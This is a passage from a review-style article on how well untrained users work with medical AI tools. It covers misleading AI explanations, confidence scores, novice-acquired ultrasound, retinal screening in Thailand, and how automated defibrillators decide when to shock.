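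The physicians also seem to have underused the AI. They would have more than doubled their score by entering its prediction as their first diagnosis every time.

A better test of expertise came from 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI was right. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer, and there would be many of them on such a hard task. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate unaided (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). A lay person who was right 70% of the time and never looked at the AI would have a 9% chance of misjudging both of the photographs that the AI got wrong.

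With written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. Among lay people, the explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong.

### Misleading explanations and novices

Medical students early in their training know more than the public but cannot yet diagnose reliably. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. They randomly assigned the students to three equal groups, which received correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none.

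*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students without explanations got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading ones 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence equally, from about 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. With misleading explanations, students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

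Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones. Their evidence for the harm is strong. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, so students picked that option about 64% of the time. Students without explanations picked it about 20% of the time.

The lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to interpret. Students followed misleading explanations 64% of the time but correct ones only 23%, whereas deference alone would have produced similar rates. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that ready-made answers may discourage active thinking, but a student who just copied the answer would still have scored well. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to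 one option. The questions were also extremely hard for these students, since 21% is about what guessing among five options would give.

A larger experiment did find a benefit. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China advice from GPT-4o on which of five medications to prescribe. The advice was right 73% of the time, and only some students saw the reasoning behind it. Compared with advice alone, the reasoning raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

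On these figures, adding an explanation to the advice helps on average if the advice is right more than about 44% of the time. For Xu and colleagues' lay participants, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 58%, comparing the written explanation with the prediction alone. Most tools people would consider using are more accurate than that, so explanations may raise average accuracy even though they make users more likely to follow wrong advice.

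Khanna and colleagues attribute both effects to the way language models write. People who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge, and listeners can notice this. The model's explanations were equally fluent whether its advice was right or wrong, so students could not use their quality to judge the advice. Students who scored well but felt unsure lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, 12.4 points. Like the very experienced radiologists in the earlier mammogram example, they had more right answers to lose.

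### Explanations and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. They can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or verify the answer, perhaps with the help of the explanation. On this theory, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes the answer easier to check. If checking the explanation takes as much work as the original problem, people have no more reason to verify than before.

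Fok and Weld's argument about verification is similar, since a path drawn through a maze is cheap to check.

Both arguments assume that the user would recognise an error if she looked for one. Suppose the tool is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, a check catches an error with probability $q$, catching one is worth $v$, and checking costs $c$. Checking is worthwhile when

$$e\,q\,v > c$$

An explanation can help by lowering $c$ or raising $q$. For a nurse who cannot read a heart scan, $q$ is close to zero, so checking is pointless however easy it becomes. A heat map over the scan would help her find the relevant area, but she still could not tell whether that area looked normal.

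Specialists can sometimes use explanations that would be useless to a non-specialist. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI support alone and 82.7% accurate when it included explanations based on features dermatologists already look for. The gain was modest and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. In an earlier study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased trust and confidence but not accuracy.

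In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people shown similar photographs as an explanation did 17.0 points worse when the AI was wrong, a larger drop than with the prediction alone. One likely reason is that all the photographs carried the same label as the prediction. Someone whose harmless mole had been labelled as melanoma saw only melanomas to compare it with. Xu and colleagues suggest this format for the public because it encourages active comparison, and it looks like the best candidate for an explanation that lay people could check, since comparing pictures takes no medical vocabulary. Showing the closest examples of both melanomas and harmless moles would test it more fairly.

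Lay people do better with evidence they can read. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly rated these the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also supplied a written explanation, so an explanation can draw attention away from better evidence.

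In medicine this helps with only part of the problem. A patient can confirm that a chatbot has her symptoms and their dates right, but not that the diagnosis follows from them. People who have access to sources also may not look at them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which participants opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time.

### Confidence scores

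A confidence score is easier for a user to interpret than an explanation, because she needs no medical knowledge to see that 60% is lower than 95%. But the score needs to be well calibrated for her patients, and she needs to know what to do when it is low.

When a user disagrees with a yes/no tool that has a calibrated confidence score, and her errors are independent of the tool's, she should keep her own answer only if the tool's stated confidence is lower than her own accuracy. For example, if the tool's output is "abnormal, 60%" and a skilled user who is right 84% of the time thinks the scan is normal, the chance that it is normal is about 78%, so she should overrule the tool. If an untrained operator who is right 56% of the time thinks the same scan is normal, the chance that it is normal is only 46%, so she should follow the tool. The untrained operator should overrule the tool only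 when its stated confidence is between 50% and 56%.

A low confidence score is useful to an untrained operator mainly as a reason to repeat the scan or refer the patient, so a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves most of the score's information unused.

There is little experimental evidence that confidence scores alone prevent overreliance. In Xu and colleagues' study, people who saw a prediction without an explanation also saw the model's confidence, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 in the second. The researchers suggest that the probabilities left students unsure and that a convincing explanation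 then resolved their doubt. This comparison measures only the effect of adding an explanation within each format, so it does not show that probabilities are harmful by themselves.

Another approach is to have users estimate how far to trust the tool. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that adding this step did not improve physicians' diagnoses. The physicians who did it overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and no part of the procedure would have revealed the error to them.

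### Guessing before seeing the answer

Some researchers recommend "cognitive forcing", which includes making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Users then have to think about the case and cannot anchor their judgement on the AI's. Zewe reports that Xu and colleagues' results point towards this design.

The results are less clear than the recommendation. In half of the design, people judged each photograph first and then saw the AI's prediction. In the other half, they saw the prediction first and then reconsidered with it hidden. After both rounds, accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either lay people or physicians. The share of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, but this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The 2025 abstract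 stated that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, whereas the published abstract says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

Making a first guess does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, all the students gave probabilities for the five medications before they saw the AI's recommendation, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them.

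Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also raise confidence without changing many answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms and then reviewed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. The study had no group who reviewed the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking twice.

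The value of a first guess depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a yes/no tool is 90% accurate and the user's errors are independent of the tool's. When a user who is right 84% of the time disagrees with the tool, the chance that the tool is wrong rises from 10% to 37%, which is a good reason to look again. When an untrained operator who is right 56% of the time disagrees, it rises only to 12%. She will disagree with the tool in 45% of cases, and if she sticks to her guess in a quarter of those, her final accuracy will be about 81%, below the tool's 90%. Committing to a guess first could easily do her more harm than good.

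### Warnings and second opinions from other models

A warning about a particular output shows the user where to be careful, unlike the general warnings that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Such a warning is possible only if something other than the user can detect the problem.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In a randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating, from green to red, for each recommendation. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three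 language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The traffic light seems more promising for untrained users because it adds evidence about the particular case and does not require them to find the error.

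Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch, however, because people put them there and a second model has no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors could be harder to catch if models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a yes/no tool and a second model are each 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, and the answers they agree on are right 98.8% of the time. If the second model repeats half of the tool's errors, they agree more often, on 90% of cases, but those answers are right only 94.4% of the time.

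Unlike a physician, an untrained operator who sees a red light cannot go back to the case and work out what is wrong. In both examples, the tool has only a 50% chance of being right when the two models disagree, so the operator needs someone to refer the patient to.

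## Collecting good input with untrained operators

Participants in those experiments judged photographs and written cases that other people had prepared. A nurse using an ultrasound probe has to capture the image herself, and a tool that is accurate on good images may be wrong if hers is poor. A chatbot may likewise be wrong if the user describes symptoms incompletely.

### Why an accurate model can fail on a novice's images

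An image model learns from example images which patterns go with which diagnosis. If specialists took those images, nearly all show the right part of the body from a suitable angle. A novice may tilt the ultrasound probe and image the heart off-centre, which makes the main pumping chamber look shorter than it is. A cardiologist would recognise the slanted cut, but software may measure the shortened chamber and report a wrong volume. Huh and Park warn that models trained on experts' images may not work on novices' images unless the training data include some. They also point out that if the operator never gets the right view, neither an expert nor a program can recover the missing information later.

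A study of collapsed lungs suggests how much accuracy a tool can lose when untrained operators collect its input. On ultrasound, the surface of a healthy lung slides against the chest wall with each breath, but the sliding stops where air separates them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound* (Cote, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects missing sliding. In an earlier validation on 818 clips, the model's sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 88%. Medical students and bedside nurses with no ultrasound training then received five minutes of instruction and scanned hospital patients whose chest tubes had just been removed. On their clips, the model's sensitivity was about 78% and its specificity 83%.

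The model missed 22 of the 98 abnormal clips. It would have missed about six at the earlier sensitivity. Of its positive results, 40% were correct. In the same patients, 53% would have been correct at the earlier sensitivity and specificity.

The novices were probably not the only cause. They used the probe's abdominal setting, while the model had been trained mainly on clips taken with the lung setting, and recalibrating it on 12 patients may not have fully corrected for this. Compared with earlier bedside work using clips taken by experts, where sensitivity was 93% and specificity 82%, the loss was almost entirely in sensitivity, which is the more dangerous kind for a test meant to rule out a collapsed lung.

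The study may also understate the problem, because it judged the model against experts who looked at the same clips. If a nurse held the probe over a healthy part of a partly collapsed lung, the experts and the model would both report normal sliding, and the result would count as correct. Cote and colleagues also left out 80 of the 848 clips because the experts could not tell whether the lung was sliding, but a nurse on a ward would not know which clips to leave out.

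The results look much better when judged against chest X-rays. The model flagged every patient whose X-ray showed a collapsed lung when the scan was done right after the tube came out, and 93% when it was done later. But there were only 13 or 14 such patients, and a single positive clip was enough to flag a patient. If a patient with healthy lungs has five clips and errors on them are independent, a specificity of 83% per clip gives a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Cote and colleagues did not report specificity against X-rays, because X-rays miss some collapsed lungs that ultrasound detects. Several of the researchers work for the company that made the model.

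A wrong answer may look the same on the screen whether the cause is a bad picture, an error in the model or an unusual patient. Elnaeem (2026) writes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that a system that receives a poor or wrongly labelled view will produce "a confident but wrong output". An untrained operator cannot read the picture, so she needs the device to detect a bad one, preferably while the patient is still there.

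### From the probe to the answer

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Caption Guidance, the first software to coach people in real time as they take medical images. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN190040)* describes its main features as instructions for moving the probe, a live quality meter and automatic capture. A separate program can then interpret the clips.

The instructions imitate what an experienced sonographer would do with the probe to reach a standard view of the heart. Their developers used more than five million observations of how moving a probe changes the picture, according to *Artificial Intelligence Guides Novice Users to Obtain Diagnostic Quality Echocardiograms* (2020), a press release from the American Society of Echocardiography. A newer product, HeartFocus, shows the probe's current position as an oval on top of an arrow that marks the target.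 This display appears once the software has detected anatomical landmarks, according to Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*. An operator who starts in the wrong place may therefore see a moving grey picture with no cue, which is frustrating but shows her that she has not found the heart.

The quality meter estimates how useful the clip would be for diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Point-of-Care Echocardiography* (East, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that goes from white through yellow to green. If it stays yellow, the operator knows that the picture is poor, but not whether she is holding the probe badly or the patient is hard to scan. It is worse if the meter turns green when the picture is poor, because she then has a reason to stop trying for a better one.

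Studies that use the meter to measure image quality cannot show how often the meter is wrong. *Artificial intelligence guided nonexpert echocardiogram*, for example, defines image quality by the device's own score. It reports 887 scans by 10 examiners, mostly of different young, healthy adults.

HeartFocus automatically saves a clip when the picture is good enough. If that never happens, the operator can save the best clip so far, a feature the older product also has, according to Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*. HeartFocus also has a manual record button. In the study by Trost and colleagues, cardiologists found 99.7% of the automatic clips adequate for diagnosis, compared with 93.9% of the best-so-far clips and 40.5% of the manual ones. Manual clips made up 11% of the total but, on these figures, about four-fifths of the inadequate ones. An operator with no medical knowledge can tell when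 she had to press the button herself, so a device could use that button press as a warning sign.

The interpretation program has to identify which view each clip shows, choose the best clips and calculate a result such as the ejection fraction. It can also give a failure alert, a message that a result is missing or unreliable. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220063)*, Caption's interpretation software can indicate that no clip is good enough to estimate the ejection fraction, based on a quality score with preset thresholds. A clip that barely passes can still produce an estimate, and unless the screen also shows the quality score, that estimate will look as reliable as one from a perfect clip.

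An alert also has to arrive while the operator can still repeat the scan. In Tromp and colleagues' Tunisian study, nurses uploaded their images for analysis when Wi-Fi was available. A nurse who learned of a failed scan only after leaving the patient's home would have to go back.

### Adequate scans in hospitals and in the community

*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021) provided the early evidence for Caption Guidance. After a short course, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients, 240 in all. A panel of expert cardiologists, who did not know who had done each scan, found 98.8% of the nurses' scans adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

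This result measures whether experts could form an opinion from the scan, not whether that opinion was right or whether software would have reached the same one. If a program gave the right answer on 90% of adequate scans, about 89% of all patients would have both an adequate scan and a right answer.

The nurses also did much worse on some structures. About 57% of their scans were adequate for judging the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein that carries blood to the heart, compared with 91.5% of the sonographers' scans, according to HospiMedica's *AI Guidance Helps Novices Perform Echocardiography*.

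Trost and colleagues repeated the design with HeartFocus at one hospital in France and one in the United States. All 240 novice scans were adequate for the four main judgements, including the size and function of the left ventricle. About 8% of the recorded clips were inadequate, but no scan failed as a result, because a cardiologist who cannot use one view of the ventricle can often use another. The software's maker paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

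*Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studied 181 people in rural and remote Australia. Novice operators used Caption's guidance software outside hospital cardiology departments and received feedback mainly when a site requested it. The researchers scored parasternal images, taken with the probe beside the breastbone, separately from apical images, taken lower on the left side of the chest, near the tip of the heart.

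| | Narang and colleagues | Trost and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two US hospitals | Teaching hospitals in France and the US | Two rural towns and four remote communities |
| Operators | 8 nurses | 8 nurses | 6 nurses, 2 doctors, 2 Aboriginal health workers |
| What counted as success | Experts could judge the left ventricle from the whole scan | Experts could judge the left ventricle from the whole scan | At least half of the images from a position scored 3 or more out of 5 |
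| Result | 98.8% | 100% | 72% parasternal, 55% apical, 45% both |

The percentages in the last row are not directly comparable. A patient in the Australian study could have one clear picture of the left ventricle, enough to judge its size roughly, and still count as a failure. One sonographer scored all of that study's images and a second reader scored some of them, whereas Trost and colleagues accepted a clip if three of five cardiologists rated it adequate.

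Still, the criteria probably do not explain the whole gap. Trost and colleagues reported each view separately on the same five-point scale, and the apical view with the lowest success rate among their novices was adequate in 82.5% of patients. In the Australian study, no apical view was adequate in more than 80%. Obesity was only slightly more common among the Australian patients (25%, compared with 21%), so it probably explains little of the difference. Wright and colleagues suggest that novices in a hospital benefit from being near people who scan hearts every day. They conclude that the method is better suited to occasional use where no sonographer is available than to routinely replacing sonographers.

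Apical images may not always be harder for novices. The pattern was partly reversed in *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*, an early study of 19 first-semester medical students. According to Wright and colleagues' summary of that study, images were adequate in 86% of scans for one apical view but only 58% for the parasternal view. All three views were adequate in 44% of scans, so a tool that needs several views will often lack an adequate image of at least one.

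### Body size, profession and practice

Larger people were harder to scan from the apical position. Based on Wright and colleagues' figures, a patient whose body surface area was 0.3 square metres above average (about one standard deviation) would have roughly a 41% chance of adequate apical images, compared with 55% for an average patient. People with high blood pressure were also less likely to have a complete scan, for unclear reasons. Since high blood pressure can lead to heart failure, some of the people who most need the scan may be less likely to get a usable one. An accuracy figure based only on usable scans would exclude the patients who didn't get one.

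The effects of profession and practice are much less certain. In the main analysis, the odds of a complete scan were almost four times as high when a doctor did it, and nearly three times as high after an operator's first ten scans. But there were only two doctors, and they did 61% of the scans, so one skilled person could have produced both results. People who found scanning easy may also have chosen to do more of it.

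When Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual operators, neither effect remained. The estimate for doctors was then compatible with anything from a tenth to more than twice the other operators' odds. The researchers called this analysis exploratory because profession and number of scans overlapped too closely to separate their effects. Data from ten operators don't justify concluding that nurses scan worse than doctors, or that ten scans are enough practice.

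A programme could test each operator instead of counting her scans. In Tunisia, nurses practised on 5 to 15 people and could take part once they had done three adequate examinations in a row. This is stricter than requiring a fixed number of scans, but a weak operator can still pass by luck. If half of a nurse's examinations are adequate and she does not improve, she has a 68% chance of getting three adequate ones in a row within 15 attempts. A better test might require, say, 13 of the last 15 examinations to be adequate, though that would take more practice patients and more of an expert's time.

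None of the three heart studies in the table included novices who scanned without AI, so they cannot show how much the guidance helped. A randomized trial can measure that effect, and *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Stanford. Huh and Park summarise it as showing faster scanning, better images or both. They also describe a trial of an abdominal scan for trauma in which guidance gave 30 beginners better images, though it made them slightly slower at first. The beginners scanned healthy volunteers, who are presumably easier to scan than trauma patients.

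### Sweeps that do not require a view

Some ultrasound protocols spare the operator the hardest part of the task, which is finding a particular view. In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe across the body along set lines, and software finds the useful frames in the recording. This suits pregnancy scans well because the womb lies behind the soft wall of the abdomen rather than ribs.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (Stringer et al., 2024) tested the method with 400 pregnant women in Zambia and North Carolina. Novices swept the abdomen with a low-cost device, and software estimated how far along the pregnancy was. Between 14 and 27 weeks, these estimates were off by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using a high-quality machine. About 91% of the novices' estimates and 92.5% of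 the sonographers' were within a week of the true value. The results held for women with a high body mass index.

The date estimates are stronger evidence than a rating of image quality because they were checked against a sonographer's first-trimester measurement of the embryo, so a bad sweep would show up as a wrong date. But the study included only single pregnancies without known abnormalities, and accurate dating does not show that the software would notice twins or a misplaced placenta.

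Lung scanning is a partial case because the operator places the probe on a fixed set of zones. Huh and Park report a multicentre study in which people without lung ultrasound expertise scanned eight zones with AI guidance, and 98.3% of their scans were of diagnostic quality. They say the software should make sure the operator covers every zone, because an incomplete scan can be falsely reassuring. In Cote and colleagues' study, most patients with missing lung sliding were missing it in only one zone, so skipping a single zone could have hidden the problem.

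There is also a sweep protocol for the heart. It uses one movement from beside the breastbone to look for rheumatic heart disease, a form of valve damage that can follow a throat infection. Wright and colleagues say the sweeping movement makes current guidance algorithms unsuitable.

### Strict quality checks in Thai eye clinics

A quality check can stop a tool from interpreting a bad picture, but someone still has to take a good one. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes this problem at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and a Google system checked the photographs for damage to the retina. Patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read the photographs, while the system could give a result within minutes.

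The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Retinal photographs come out better in the dark, when the pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought they could read themselves. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. Slow internet connections added delays.

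The share of affected patients may have been higher than 21%, because each patient has two eyes to photograph. If rejections were independent, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected image. The real share was probably lower, since small pupils and cataracts are likely to affect both eyes.

A stricter check on picture quality reduces errors but leaves more people without an answer. Suppose 80% of pictures are adequate, and a tool is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. It would then make 100 errors among 1,000 patients. A check that stops 80% of the inadequate pictures and 10% of the adequate ones would cut the errors to 48, but 240 patients would get no result, including 80 whose pictures were adequate. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to those 240 people.

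Retaking a poor image helps only if the operator can fix what made it poor. She can hold the camera steadier, for example, but can't darken a room that has no blinds. The message "too dark at the edges" would be more useful to her than "image rejected", and a clinic could count such messages to decide whether to buy curtains or retrain staff.

A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), reported results from nine clinics in the Thai national screening programme. Among 7,651 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with a sensitivity of 84.8% and a similar specificity for specialists who reviewed the images. The system could therefore be very accurate in ordinary clinics despite the trouble with photographs. But the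 programme referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combined those with signs of serious disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose images the system could not grade.

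## Instructions, thresholds and refusals

Even when a nurse has captured a usable scan, its value depends on what the tool does with the result. The tool can offer advice, issue an instruction, refuse to answer or hand the case to a remote expert. A user who cannot check the output needs to respond differently to each.

| Output | Example | What the user must do | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
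| Advice | "Abnormal, 70% likely" | Weigh it against other evidence | The user, if she knows enough |
| Instruction | "Refer to an eye clinic" | Carry it out | Nobody at the time |
| Refusal | "No result, refer" | Send the case down another route | Whoever sees the patient next |
| Handover | "Images sent to a specialist" | Collect the input and wait | The specialist |

### Whether to leave the user a choice

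The main argument for removing the user's choice is that, by the earlier arithmetic, someone who cannot tell a fairly accurate tool's right outputs from its wrong ones does best to follow them all. With an instruction, the user also doesn't have to interpret a probability, and people with data and time can decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, describes a Spanish programme that evaluated the same eye-screening tool as an adviser and as an autonomous system. In a before-and-after study of over 42,000 patients, general practitioners caught more disease with the tool's advice. Working autonomously, the tool cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening case. The general practitioners were already screening patients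 themselves, so their results do not show that advice would help someone who can't read a retinal photograph.

When users follow an instruction they cannot check, every error in it reaches the patient. The instruction is also based only on the data the tool receives, while the user can see the whole person. And if no clinician reviews the cases, the developers hear less about mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this loss of continual feedback as a trade-off for reaching more people with autonomous eye screening. It is also unclear who is responsible for a wrong instruction. The manufacturer of one eye-screening system accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

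Whether an untrained operator should overrule an accurate tool depends largely on whether she has evidence that the tool lacks. Seeing a supposedly lifeless patient sit up and talk is a good reason to overrule it, but a novice's impression of a heart scan is not. It therefore makes sense to let her stop the tool because of plain facts like the patient talking, but not to let her change the measurement itself.

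### How a defibrillator decides

The automated external defibrillator (AED), which dates from 1979, is the oldest widely used device that works this way. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. An electric shock can help if the cause is ventricular fibrillation, in which the main chambers quiver chaotically, or ventricular tachycardia, a very fast rhythm. It doesn't help if the heart has no electrical activity (asystole).

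The user of an automated external defibrillator sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical signal through them. Software examines features of a few seconds of the signal, such as its rate, height and shape, and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. According to the FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a semi-automated device then prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated one delivers it without a button press. If the software does not find a shockable rhythm, the button does nothing and a recorded voice tells the user to continue chest compressions.

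She therefore cannot shock someone on her own judgement. This matters because bystanders may attach the pads to a person who has only fainted, and a shock can disrupt a normal heartbeat. In asystole, a shock would interrupt compressions without helping the patient.

In 1997, the American Heart Association set separate performance goals for automated external defibrillators (AEDs) for each kind of heart rhythm. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* explains that the goals differ because the risks and benefits of a shock vary by rhythm. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, compared these goals with recordings from children treated by the Paris Fire Brigade.

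| Rhythm | Correct response | Goal | Children in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 71 of 73 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 2 of 6 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 114 of 114 |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 985 of 985 |
| Other rhythms that a shock would not help | No shock | Over 95% | 413 of 416 |

The standard's goal for fibrillation covers only its coarse form, which has large waves. The devices also advised a shock for 3 of 6 recordings of fine fibrillation, a fainter form. Some of the missed tachycardias were just below the software's limit of 150 beats a minute. Two of the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

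HMP Global Learning Network considers a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, used on hospital patients of whom 23% had a shockable rhythm. It calculates that an instruction to shock would be right 96.4% of the time and an instruction not to shock 97.1% of the time.

The goals apply to clean recordings, which are rare in cardiac arrest. An early device recognised 88% of fibrillation episodes in a library of recordings but only 52% in patients treated by firefighters, and its developers had to redesign the software. Chest compressions are a particular problem because they add large waves to the signal. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, a commercial algorithm detected all the fibrillation in clean recordings but only about 72% in recordings with added compression noise.

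AEDs have traditionally told everyone to stand clear during the analysis, which interrupts compressions for several seconds. A newer design starts its analysis during compressions. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports that this design had an overall sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real cardiac arrests. During compressions alone, it classified only 86.5% of asystole recordings correctly.

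### Untrained users and field errors

Lay people can follow an AED's instructions quickly. Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly* describes a Seattle study in which schoolchildren used an AED in a mock cardiac arrest after one minute of teaching. They took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for paramedics.

Lay users of defibrillators also make mistakes that the device may not detect. *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?* reports a randomized simulation with 90 lay users. About a quarter put a pad in the wrong place, a similar share left the cover on a pad, and 12% did not connect the cable. Users guided by a dispatcher on a voice or video call switched the device on sooner but took about twice as long to attach the pads, so their first shock came 9 to 22 seconds later than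 that of users without a call.

Only 5 of the 90 users in the simulation cleared other people away before delivering the shock. One reason to keep the button is that a person can check that nobody is touching the patient, but these users mostly skipped that check. People may be more careful when the shock is real.

*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) examined 3,448 heart rhythms recorded during actual emergencies in Boston in the 1990s. Device and operator together delivered a shock for 81% of the shockable rhythms and withheld it for 99.9% of the others. Of the 132 errors, 130 were missed shocks and two were inappropriate shocks. The study attributed 70 errors to operators and 55 to the device. Without the operator errors, about 91% of the shockable rhythms would have received a shock.

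A later Dutch study found a higher level of accuracy. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, analysed 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014. The devices had a sensitivity of 99% for coarse fibrillation and a specificity of 98%. There were three kinds of error:

- The device wrongly advised a shock 44 times. Zijlstra and colleagues traced 28 of these to the operator and 15 to the device.
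- The device wrongly advised against a shock 26 times, 6 of them because of the operator.
- The device advised a shock but the patient did not get one, 59 times. In 33 cases the operator did not deliver it, in 17 someone removed the device, in 8 the operator pressed the off button, and one had another cause.

Zijlstra and colleagues' figures show that fully automatic devices could have prevented at most 58 of the 129 errors, although their paper suggests such devices might prevent most of them. Preventing even those 58 would have required the shock to come before someone removed the device or switched it off. Some of those removals may have been sensible, for example if an ambulance crew had arrived with its own equipment. Fully automatic devices would also have carried out all 44 wrong instructions to shock, though this might have done little harm, since only two of those instructions led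 to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

An AED can also fail altogether. According to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016), the FDA received about 72,000 reports of adverse events between January 2005 and September 2014, and manufacturers began over 100 recalls. The failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of uses, but these reports and recalls led the FDA to tighten its approval process.

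### Eye screening without a specialist

Treatment for diabetic eye disease, which the Thai clinics screened for, works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The system looked for more than mild disease, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist. A specialist reading centre set the reference standard using wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness, both taken by expert photographers.

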